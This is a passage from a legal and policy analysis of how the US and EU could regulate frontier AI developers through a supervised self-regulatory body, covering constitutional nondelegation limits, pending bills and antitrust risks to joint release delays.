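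The danger of capture is probably greater in AI than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,200 member brokerages, whereas an AI body might start with three or four members, each with a lot of money at stake in every test. Thomas's elections and computing levy would reduce the problem, but three companies could easily agree on a list of candidates who favor them.

Thomas defends the SRO mainly because it could pay market rates and use its members' knowledge to write rules faster than an agency. He puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year and argues that Congress will not let civil servants earn that much. The SRO would also keep some political independence because presidents could not remove its board, whereas they can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

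The argument about pay is the strongest, though Congress has sometimes been more flexible than Thomas suggests. The agency that supervises national banks is funded by their fees and sets its own pay scales, and drug companies have paid for much of the Food and Drug Administration's review work since 1992. OpenAI wants CAISI to have the special hiring powers that Congress gave the federal semiconductor programme. But none of these arrangements comes close to paying an engineer $1 million, and it's hard to imagine a senator defending that salary to voters.

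The argument about speed is weaker, because an SRO's supervisor also has to approve its rules. NERC's security standard was urgent and still took eight months, and an OpenAI or Anthropic model can be out of date by then. An SRO would gain more if it could revise technical details, such as the tasks in a cyber test, without seeking approval for each change. But those details determine who passes, so the supervisor could not safely ignore them.

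Both the SRO and the agency supervising it need expertise. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of frontier models or judging developers' safeguards. A supervisor with that weakness could not tell a good SRO rule from a bad one. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. If Congress created an SRO, it would still have to build a competent agency, though the agency could be smaller.

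If Congress will fund a capable agency, direct regulation makes it clearer who is responsible. An SRO makes more sense if Congress will not fund the testers but will fund enough experts to overrule them.

### Bills and orders by December 2026

Congress had chosen neither by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported several bills and drafts in circulation but no consensus on which ideas would survive. The frontier safety bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would mostly give new powers or tasks to federal departments and agencies, and none would set up an SRO like FINRA.

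In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a joint draft called the Great American AI Act (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026) and requires incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

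*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would stay in force, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. She published a summary of the new version on 19 November but not the full text. Other proposals are further from becoming law. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have NIST write safety standards and independent auditors check AI models against them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. Her proposal is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

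Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Under the Senate's present rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Republican support will still matter. President Trump could also veto a bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

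The White House has not filled the gap. A June executive order set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government certain models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of export controls backs the system. 李 reported that the separate draft order for a public-private regulator had stalled by September, and AP's December account mentions only the voluntary Accord and the proposals in Congress.

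### Decision A under a statute

Under Thomas's design, a great deal would have to happen before the cyber test in decision A:

1. Congress passes a statute that makes membership compulsory and the SRO's rules binding.
2. The developer's model crosses the membership threshold.
3. The SRO's staff draft a rule that models must pass the cyber evaluation before release, and the board approves it.
4. The supervisor approves the rule.

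After the failed test, the developer could contest the finding in a settlement process and then in a formal hearing. It could appeal first to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

Thomas doesn't discuss whether a developer would have to delay release during these appeals, but his rule suggests that it would, because a model has to pass before its developer can deploy it. The SRO would hardly need the 30-day order, since the model would stay off the market until it passed or the result was overturned. The statute should set out when the supervisor or a court may grant a developer's request to release the model in the meantime.

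Congress could instead copy FINRA's disciplinary procedure, which punishes firms for what they have already done. An appeal within FINRA or to the SEC normally puts a suspension on hold, so a 30-day delay on releasing a model might not begin until the SEC had ruled, perhaps years later, when the model would be obsolete. For emergencies, FINRA has a faster procedure, the temporary cease-and-desist order. FINRA must hold a hearing within 15 days of notifying the firm, and the panel must decide within ten days of receiving the transcript. An appeal does not suspend this order, but a developer could still release its model before the panel ruled.

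| Design | What must happen before the delay binds | Does the release wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas's SRO | Rule approved in advance; model fails | Apparently yes, including during appeals |
| FINRA's ordinary discipline | Hearing, internal appeal and SEC review, if the developer uses them all | No |
| FINRA's emergency order | Hearing and panel decision, in about 25 days | Only once the panel rules |
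| NERC's timing for fines | Hearing, filing with the agency, then 31 days | No |
| Google's FARO | No power to delay described | No |
| OpenAI's framework | CAISI cannot impose a delay | Only until the evaluation ends or its deadline passes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department persuades a federal judge | Only once the judge orders it |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk and issues an order | Only once the Secretary issues the order |

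A failed evaluation might not be enough under the last two designs. A model that completes 14 hacking tasks when the limit is 10 has broken the standard, but a judge may doubt that it threatens $1 billion in damage, and the Secretary may not consider the risk catastrophic or imminent.

Requiring a model to pass a test before release makes the developer bear the cost if the test is faulty. If the evaluators had misconfigured their software, the developer in decision A could lose $200 million while it proved the mistake, and an SRO run partly by its rivals might be slow to respond. Congress could require different staff to run a second test within a week and the supervisor to rule a few days later. That timetable would leave most of the 30 days remaining if the developer was right, but the supervisor would need enough engineers to check the result in time.

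## Constitutional limits on giving public power to private bodies

Even if Congress passed a statute like Thomas's, a developer whose model the SRO had blocked could challenge the statute in court. The developer would argue that it violates the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that the government may not give a private body unsupervised governmental power.

The doctrine covers only power that comes from the government. If SAFA's members agree by contract to obey its delay orders, SAFA is using power that its members gave it, and a member that objects has to rely on contract or competition law.

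### The test American courts apply

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two sources in the Constitution, although no clause mentions private regulators. First, the Constitution divides federal power among Congress, the president and the courts, which may not give that power to others. Second, the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law, and a company regulated by its competitors can hardly expect fair process.

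Both concerns arose in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let the largest coal producers and the miners agree on wages and hours, and the agreement then bound smaller producers that had no part in it. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and struck it down. Under a later law, boards of coal producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The producers presumably still wanted high prices, but the commission made the decision.

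A statute that simply made SAFA's votes binding on Meta would resemble the law in *Carter Coal*, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be writing rules for a rival. If SAFA could only propose rules to the Commerce Department, the statute would look more like the one in *Adkins*.

The agency may not have to scrutinise a private body's recommendations closely before approving them. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that helps make phone and internet service affordable, to which telecommunications companies must contribute. A private non-profit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these figures to set the contributions. Challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the figures. The Court considered it enough that a private body's recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's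 say-so, regardless of how freely given". It also relied on the FCC's power to revise the figures and to hear complaints against the non-profit afresh.

Someone drafting an AI statute can derive four questions from these cases.

1. Does the private body's decision bind anyone because the government has given it power? If not, the doctrine doesn't apply.
2. Must a public official approve the decision before it takes effect?
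3. Can the official change the decision on policy grounds, or only check that it complies with the statute?
4. If the body punishes someone, can an official intervene before the punishment does lasting harm?

Courts mostly agree about rulemaking by private bodies, because an agency can read a rule before it takes effect. They disagree about enforcement, where the agency may not see a case until someone appeals.

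### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, had begun charging customers $5,000 a month for an account. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found that it had misused customers' money. The panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told the firm to repay about $2.3 million and stop the conduct. Alpine's appeal within FINRA suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop. In 2023 FINRA's enforcement staff accused Alpine of breaking that order thousands of times and opened an expedited case. That case could have led to Alpine's immediate expulsion, before the SEC had reviewed FINRA's decision.

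Alpine sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party while its case continues. A district judge refused, but in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, granted part of Alpine's request.

The court was concerned that the expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it. A firm outside FINRA cannot do most kinds of securities business, so expulsion would probably have destroyed Alpine. The SEC could have reversed the expulsion later, but Alpine might already have closed. The SEC could also have suspended the expulsion during the appeal, but it was not required to. FINRA would in effect have forced a company out of the industry on its own, and the judges thought Alpine was likely to prove that this violated the private nondelegation doctrine.

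The injunction allowed FINRA to continue its expedited case, but FINRA couldn't expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The court didn't decide whether FINRA may fine or suspend a firm before SEC review, or whether the Constitution requires the government to appoint FINRA's officials. One judge would have stopped the expedited case altogether. Because the ruling was preliminary, the court was predicting who would win, not issuing a final judgment on FINRA. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which leaves the merits open.

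A developer using *Alpine* to challenge a 30-day delay would have to show that the delay does comparable damage. This would be hard for Google, which has other products to sell, but a start-up with one model and six weeks of cash would have a better argument.

### The horseracing cases

Congress copied the FINRA arrangement for horseracing in 2020. It recognised a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, and gave it the job of writing and enforcing rules on doping and track safety. Five of the Authority's nine governors come from outside the industry, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with the Authority and follow its rules.

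The copy left out the SEC's power to rewrite an SRO's rules. The FTC had to approve any horseracing rule that was consistent with the statute, even one it considered unwise. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional for this reason. Congress amended it within weeks. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, the US government's filing in a related case, that the new wording is almost identical to the wording that governs the SEC. The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, have since accepted the rulemaking system.

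An AI regulator modeled on NERC could face the same constitutional objection, because FERC cannot rewrite NERC's standards either. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning might not apply to FERC, which considers the public interest and so has more room to reject a standard than the FTC originally had. Giving the overseeing agency the power to rewrite the regulator's rules would still remove the doubt.

The two courts disagree on enforcement. The horseracing body can open an investigation, impose a fine and sue in federal court without asking the FTC. A punished trainer can appeal to an administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the FTC, and then to the FTC itself. Both consider the case afresh, but the penalty takes effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

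The Fifth Circuit considered review at that stage too late, reasoning that a private body was in charge of enforcing federal law and that someone under investigation might settle before the FTC saw the case. The Sixth Circuit gave more weight to the FTC's power over the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court noted that the FTC could use that power to require the horseracing body to seek permission before every enforcement action. The challengers had also attacked the whole law rather than a particular penalty, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully.

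The dispute has already reached the Supreme Court once. In October 2024 the Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's ruling while it decided how to proceed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association* (2024). On 30 June 2025, three days after deciding *Consumers' Research*, it set aside the judgments of the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits and told them to reconsider in light of that decision. The Eighth Circuit had upheld the law, according to TrueNicks' *Sixth Circuit Again Holds HISA Constitutional*.

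The two appeals courts reconsidered the law and still disagreed. The Sixth Circuit upheld it again in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit again rejected its enforcement provisions on 11 June 2026. The government then asked the Supreme Court to take the Fifth Circuit case. That request and the challengers' own were still pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

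*Consumers' Research* partly supports both sides. A horseracing penalty can take effect without the agency's approval, which favors the Fifth Circuit's view, but the Supreme Court also treated later review as evidence that the agency was in control. Until the Court rules, an AI statute would be safest if it satisfied the Fifth Circuit, because a developer based in Texas could sue there. Congress could instead require developers to bring all such challenges in Washington, D.C., where *Alpine* would govern.

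### Appointment and removal of officials

Congress could avoid the private nondelegation doctrine by making the SRO part of the government, but the Constitution's rules for government officials would then apply. Under the Appointments Clause, anyone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority is an "officer". The president must nominate officers and the Senate must confirm them, although Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior ones. FINRA uses none of these methods to fill its board and hearing panels.

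Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is already unconstitutional for this reason and that an AI version would be too. He works for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that has made the argument in court in another case. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in *Alpine*. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about a horseracing body in 2024, but the Supreme Court later set that judgment aside. The Fifth Circuit had relied on *Lebron* (1995), according to a passage quoted in *Off to the Races* on 600 Camp, a blog about that court. In *Lebron*, the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak was part of the government because Congress had created it by statute to pursue governmental aims and had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing body did not meet this test, so the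 Fifth Circuit treated its directors as private people who needed no official appointment.

*Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the court should have asked whether the directors hold the government's power. It reasons that if a private label were enough for an exemption, Congress could escape the Constitution by registering a company.

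The objection is strong, but it matters less if the agency makes the decisions. A board that can only recommend a delay has little authority of its own, so its members look less like officers. The objection would be much stronger if Thomas's elected governors could block a release themselves. Congress could also have an agency appoint the board. The SEC already appoints the board of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors. By statute the PCAOB is a private non-profit and not a government agency, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes.

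The Constitution also limits how far Congress can protect officials from removal. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the firings were lawful and the statutory limits unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes him as preserving the 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, only for an agency that exercises no executive power.

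An agency that supervised an AI SRO would certainly exercise executive power. If the SEC were the supervisor, as under the Treasury plan, the president could dismiss its commissioners over a decision about a model. *Slaughter* would make less difference at the Commerce Department, where presidents could always dismiss the secretary. The ruling may help an SRO in court, because it strengthens the line of accountability from the SRO through the agency to the president. But it weakens Thomas's hope that the SRO would be politically independent. The president could not fire the SRO's board, but the agency must be able to overrule the board, and the president can fire the head of the agency. A statute could require the SRO to publish its test results before the agency decides, so that everyone could see when the agency had overruled the testers.

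### The European limits

The leading case in EU law concerns a 1950s levy on steelmakers, meant to keep down the price of imported scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, charged the levy but left two private bodies in Brussels, set up by the steel industry, to run the scheme. When the Italian steelmaker Meroni did not declare its scrap purchases, the bodies estimated them, and the High Authority demanded payment based on those estimates.

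The Court of Justice annulled the demand in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). It held that the High Authority could not give the Brussels bodies wider powers than it had itself, or exempt them from its own duties, such as giving reasons. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that a court could check against objective criteria. Delegating wide discretion would let the private bodies make economic policy in place of the institution the treaty had chosen.

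The High Authority admitted that it adopted the bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* accused the FCC of roughly the same thing, but the FCC could have changed the figures it adopted.

The Court allowed more in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). The EU had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency power to restrict short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Britain argued that ESMA had too much discretion. The Court disagreed because ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators had not dealt with adequately. Its measures also lapsed after at most three months unless it renewed them. The Court stressed that ESMA was a public body created by the EU's legislature, unlike the private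 bodies in *Meroni*.

Under these rulings, the EU could probably let a private body count how many hacking tasks a model completes and report whether the count exceeds a legal limit, but it could not let that body decide that a model is too dangerous for the European market. An EU agency could receive that power if the legislation set conditions as strict as those on ESMA's powers.

Britain has no equivalent limit, since Parliament can confer power on whomever it likes, as it did with the Takeover Panel in 2006.

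### Whether supervision cancels the gain in speed

The Cato Institute argues that giving a government agency enough control over an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) to satisfy the Constitution would defeat the purpose of having one. Loose control would let a private body exercise public power without enough accountability, but tight control would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Cato cites the history of securities regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. By 1975 Congress had given the SEC much more control over rules and discipline.

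This history supports a weaker claim than the one Cato makes. By Cato's own account, Congress expanded the SEC's powers because experience had shown that the SROs were falling short, not because a court had ordered it to. If an AI SRO passed a model that then caused a disaster, Congress would probably tighten supervision whether or not the Constitution required it.

The doctrine also does not require a long review. After *Consumers' Research*, an official could lawfully approve a new set of hacking tasks in an afternoon. An approval that quick would do little to stop three developers from choosing tests that suit them, so a good supervisor would want more time. Cato is right that supervision takes time, but most of that time is needed to catch bad decisions, and Congress would have reason to accept the delay even if courts did not require it.

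Cato's alternative is a network of specialised private bodies, each overseen by an agency with existing expertise in its field. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum tests. The private bodies would write standards, test models and audit developers. An agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, impose a sanction or suspend a model, or such decisions would take effect only after a prompt, independent agency review.

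The proposal divides regulation by function and by subject. The constitutional protection comes mainly from the division by function, which keeps coercive power with public bodies. The division by subject adds little, since a cyber body that could block a release by itself would face the same objection as a single SRO.

With separate bodies, agencies could compare them and notice which was too lenient. The developer of a model built only to design proteins might have to deal with one body instead of a regulator for everything. But for the general-purpose models that frontier developers build, every body would have to finish its work before a release. If there were four bodies, each finished on time for 90% of harmless models, and their delays were unrelated, all four would finish on time for only about 66% of them (0.9<sup>4</sup>). A single SRO would also need four kinds of test, but it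 could move engineers to whichever team was behind.

With four bodies, four sets of people would also have access to an unreleased model, and four employers would compete for the same expensive engineers. Some dangers would be hard to assign to a single body. For example, a model that escapes its developer's control by hacking into other computers poses both a cyber risk and a loss-of-control risk, and developers might argue for whichever body was easier to satisfy. Cato acknowledges this risk of forum shopping and relies on common minimum standards to limit it.

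One supervised SRO looks like the better design for a few general-purpose models, provided Congress adopts Cato's division of functions and gives the coercive decisions to the agency. Separate bodies make more sense for narrow models in fields that an agency already regulates.

### How much supervision each function needs

A private body needs more supervision the more harm it can do before a public official reviews its decision. The table lists functions from least to most coercive. The American entries are cautious readings of unsettled law.

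| Function of a private body | Supervision it probably needs in the US | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Publish tests and guidance | None | Free to do so |
| Test models that developers submit voluntarily | None, beyond contract law | Free to do so |
| Write rules that bind every frontier developer | Agency approves each rule and can rewrite it | May draft; a public institution must adopt |
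| Decide whether a model passed a legally required test | Agency approves the criteria and can quickly decide afresh | Possible if the criteria leave little discretion |
| Compel a developer to hand over records | Agency sets limits in advance and can stop a demand | A public authority should make the demand |
| Fine a developer | Agency can review the fine before the developer pays | A public authority should decide |
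| Delay a release | Agency confirms the order before it takes effect, or within days | A public authority must decide |
| Exclude a developer from the market | Agency reviews the merits first | A public authority must decide |

Decision A, the 30-day delay after a failed cyber test, belongs near the bottom of the table. In the US, the safest procedure would be for the SRO to send the test result and the developer's reply to the agency, and for an official there to issue the order. Thomas's rule, under which a model must pass before release, is a little more exposed to constitutional challenge because a private tester's finding would keep the model off the market, even though the agency would have approved the rule.

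The constitutional risk depends on how much judgement the finding involves. Sauer and colleagues defend the horseracing law using a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The private body watches a video of the race, and if the jockey appeals, an FTC judge can watch the same video. A count of completed hacking tasks is harder to check, despite looking similar, because it may change when someone repeats the test. Unless the agency has its own engineers and enough computing power to run the test again, it can only accept the SRO's result.

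The developer loses money every day the agency takes. If the agency takes three days to correct a mistaken failure, the developer loses $20 million of its $200 million gain.

Congress also has to decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the SRO's delay order stays in force, the developer will argue that no official approved it. Silence can sometimes count as approval, and the FCC's rules treated the contribution figures as approved if the agency took no action for 14 days, but a court may require more than silence when the delay would cost a company $200 million. If the order lapses instead, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. The statute could let the order stand for five days and then lapse unless a named official confirmed it, but this would work only if Congress funded enough staff to decide in that time.

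## Competition law limits on joint decisions by rivals

SAFA's members could make its delay orders binding by contract, without any statute. The private nondelegation doctrine would not stop them, but competition law might. If SAFA only advises developers to hold back a failed model for 30 days, each developer still decides for itself. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promise one another to obey such orders, they have agreed that one of them will sometimes keep a product from its customers, which looks like an agreement between rivals to restrict output.

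A developer that wanted to release early could argue in its defence that the agreement to delay breaks competition law. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that courts may not enforce a promise if carrying it out would break the antitrust laws. In the EU, an agreement that breaches the competition rules is automatically void. A delay clause that fails under competition law therefore binds no one, and the members may owe damages for agreeing to it.

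### The Sherman Act's two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, courts hold certain agreements between competitors illegal without examining their effects, including price fixing and bare agreements to cut output. Under the rule of reason, courts ask whether the agreement harmed competition, whether it also benefited competition, and whether the parties could have achieved those benefits less restrictively. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases but have almost no defence under the per se rule.

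The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output. It contrasts this with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable, which carries much less legal risk.

A good motive doesn't make a bare restriction on competition lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous for engineering, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably prevents agencies and courts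 from offsetting a loss of competition with a gain in safety.

SAFA would do better to argue that the delay helps competition. Few business customers can judge a model's cyber risk for themselves, and more of them might buy if they knew every member's model had passed the same test. That assurance would be worthless if members could release models that had failed. Courts call a restraint ancillary when a useful joint project reasonably needs it, and they generally apply the rule of reason to such restraints.

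This argument is strongest when a single model has failed a published test and must wait for a fixed time. It is weak for an agreement that everyone will train models more slowly, because customers get no joint product. According to Holland & Knight, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that coordination could include limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI. Such limits would be much harder to defend than decision A.

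### Why incorporation doesn't help

A company cannot conspire with itself, but registering SAFA would not necessarily turn its founders' votes into the decisions of one firm. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the National Football League's teams argued that they acted as one firm when they licensed their trademarks through a jointly owned corporation. The corporation had given Reebok an exclusive licence to make hats with team logos, and American Needle, a hat maker that lost its own licence, sued. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 1 applied, because the teams controlled the corporation and were separate businesses that could have competed to sell licences.

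A SAFA board on which three developers vote on one another's releases would fit that description closely. Independent directors would make it harder to claim that rivals were controlling each other's output. But the developers' contracts to obey those directors would still be agreements between competitors, and a court would have to judge them.

### Exclusion, volunteers and packed votes

A joint body can also break antitrust law by shutting someone out. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas dealers who were not members, without giving the dealers reasons or a hearing. The exchange argued that its role under the securities laws excused the boycott, but in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) the Supreme Court held that the exchange could not justify the harm without a fair procedure.

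*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) limited that lesson. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them without a hearing. The Court held that the lack of a hearing was not in itself an antitrust violation. The per se rule would apply only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete.

Expulsion from SAFA would deter the developer in decision A only if membership was worth more than the $200 million it could gain by releasing early. Membership might be worth that much if cloud providers or large customers refused to deal with outsiders, but then SAFA would control something its rivals needed. A court will therefore examine expulsion more carefully the more effective it is as a sanction.

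A joint body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. An executive of its leading competitor was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and the reply, on the society's letterhead, implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The competitor's salespeople then used the letter against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held the society liable because it had put the volunteers in a position to speak in its name, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

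SAFA would need engineers from its member companies, since few other people understand frontier models. If a Google engineer on a SAFA committee wrote that a start-up's testing method was unreliable, SAFA could owe the start-up damages. This risk of liability is another reason to keep competitors off the panels that rule on particular models. SAFA's own staff should also check every interpretation it sends out.

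At its 1980 meeting, the National Fire Protection Association voted on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, piping that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Companies may normally lobby the government together, even to hurt a rival, without breaking antitrust law. The steel makers claimed this protection because many states and cities adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

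A SAFA standard could also be incorporated by reference into legislation, as the previous examples show, and the same reasoning would apply to a vote that three developers had arranged in advance. The three could still jointly ask Congress for a law requiring all developers to delay failed models, because rivals may jointly ask the government to impose a restriction that they could not lawfully impose by agreement.

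A state could give SAFA public power, but this would not automatically protect it from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, and practising dentists held six of its eight seats. It sent letters ordering beauticians and other non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service they sold for less than dentists did. Antitrust law generally exempts states that choose to replace competition with regulation. But in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active competitors has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. Active supervision requires a state official with no stake in the market to review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to veto or change them.

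California would have to provide that supervision if it gave SAFA the power to block releases. The case does not govern a federal body, which would need Congress to write an exemption or a court to infer one. Courts infer one more readily when an agency such as the SEC closely supervises a self-regulatory organisation.

### Protections and their gaps

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge the standards work of qualifying bodies under the rule of reason. Successful private plaintiffs can usually recover three times their loss, but a qualifying body that notifies the government in time owes only the loss itself, plus costs. To qualify, a body needs procedures that provide for openness, balance, due process, consensus and appeals. Three companies that decided everything among themselves would probably not qualify.

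Even if SAFA met those conditions, the Act would leave two large gaps. It protects the standards organisation but not the companies taking part, so Google would still face triple damages. It also covers only developing voluntary consensus standards and using them to assess conformity. SAFA could write a cyber test and score a model under the Act, but an order to keep the model off the market probably falls outside it.

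The founders could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The department told a conference in March that it wanted to give companies clearer guidance on collaborations (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). It relaunched the letter programme on 8 July. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had given Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter doesn't stop a state or a customer from suing, though a court may find the department's reasoning persuasive.

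Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets competitors cooperate for national defence, offers stronger protection. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the president must initiate a voluntary agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must then find that it is necessary for a defence objective and that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably achieve it. The agreement is normally published, and meetings are public unless defence or confidentiality requires otherwise. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence to antitrust claims, unless their purpose was to violate the antitrust laws.

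President Trump has authorised this exemption twice in his second term, for munitions and for nuclear energy. A cyber test for frontier models could plausibly serve national defence, and an agreement could include a delay. But the president would have to want it, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". The limits of the protection are also uncertain, since no court has published a decision on them.

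Congress can provide the most certain protection by writing an exemption. In 2004 it exempted the programme that matches American medical graduates with hospitals, after young doctors sued over it. An exemption for AI could name the permitted conduct, such as delaying a model for up to 30 days after it fails an approved test. Like section 708, it would only remove a legal obstacle, so a contract or an order would still have to create the duty to wait.

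### European and British law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit production or "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. SAFA's members should therefore treat its tests as a minimum and remain free to delay a model longer, or make it safer, than the tests require.

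Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, access to the standard is fair, and companies have no duty to comply. A binding standard isn't automatically illegal, but it needs its own assessment.

Under two Court of Justice judgments, binding rules with a legitimate purpose can be lawful. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court upheld a Dutch Bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the Bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), a case about two long-distance swimmers banned for doping, the Court held that competition law applied to the anti-doping rules, but that restrictions inherent in fair sport did not breach Article 101 if they went no further than necessary.

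The Court narrowed this route in *European Superleague Company* (2023). FIFA and its European counterpart, UEFA, required prior approval for new competitions and threatened to ban clubs and players that joined a breakaway league. The Court held that the reasoning in *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* does not apply to conduct whose object is to restrict competition. Such conduct needs an exemption under Article 101(3), for which the parties must prove that it brings real efficiencies, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, is indispensable and leaves competition in the market.

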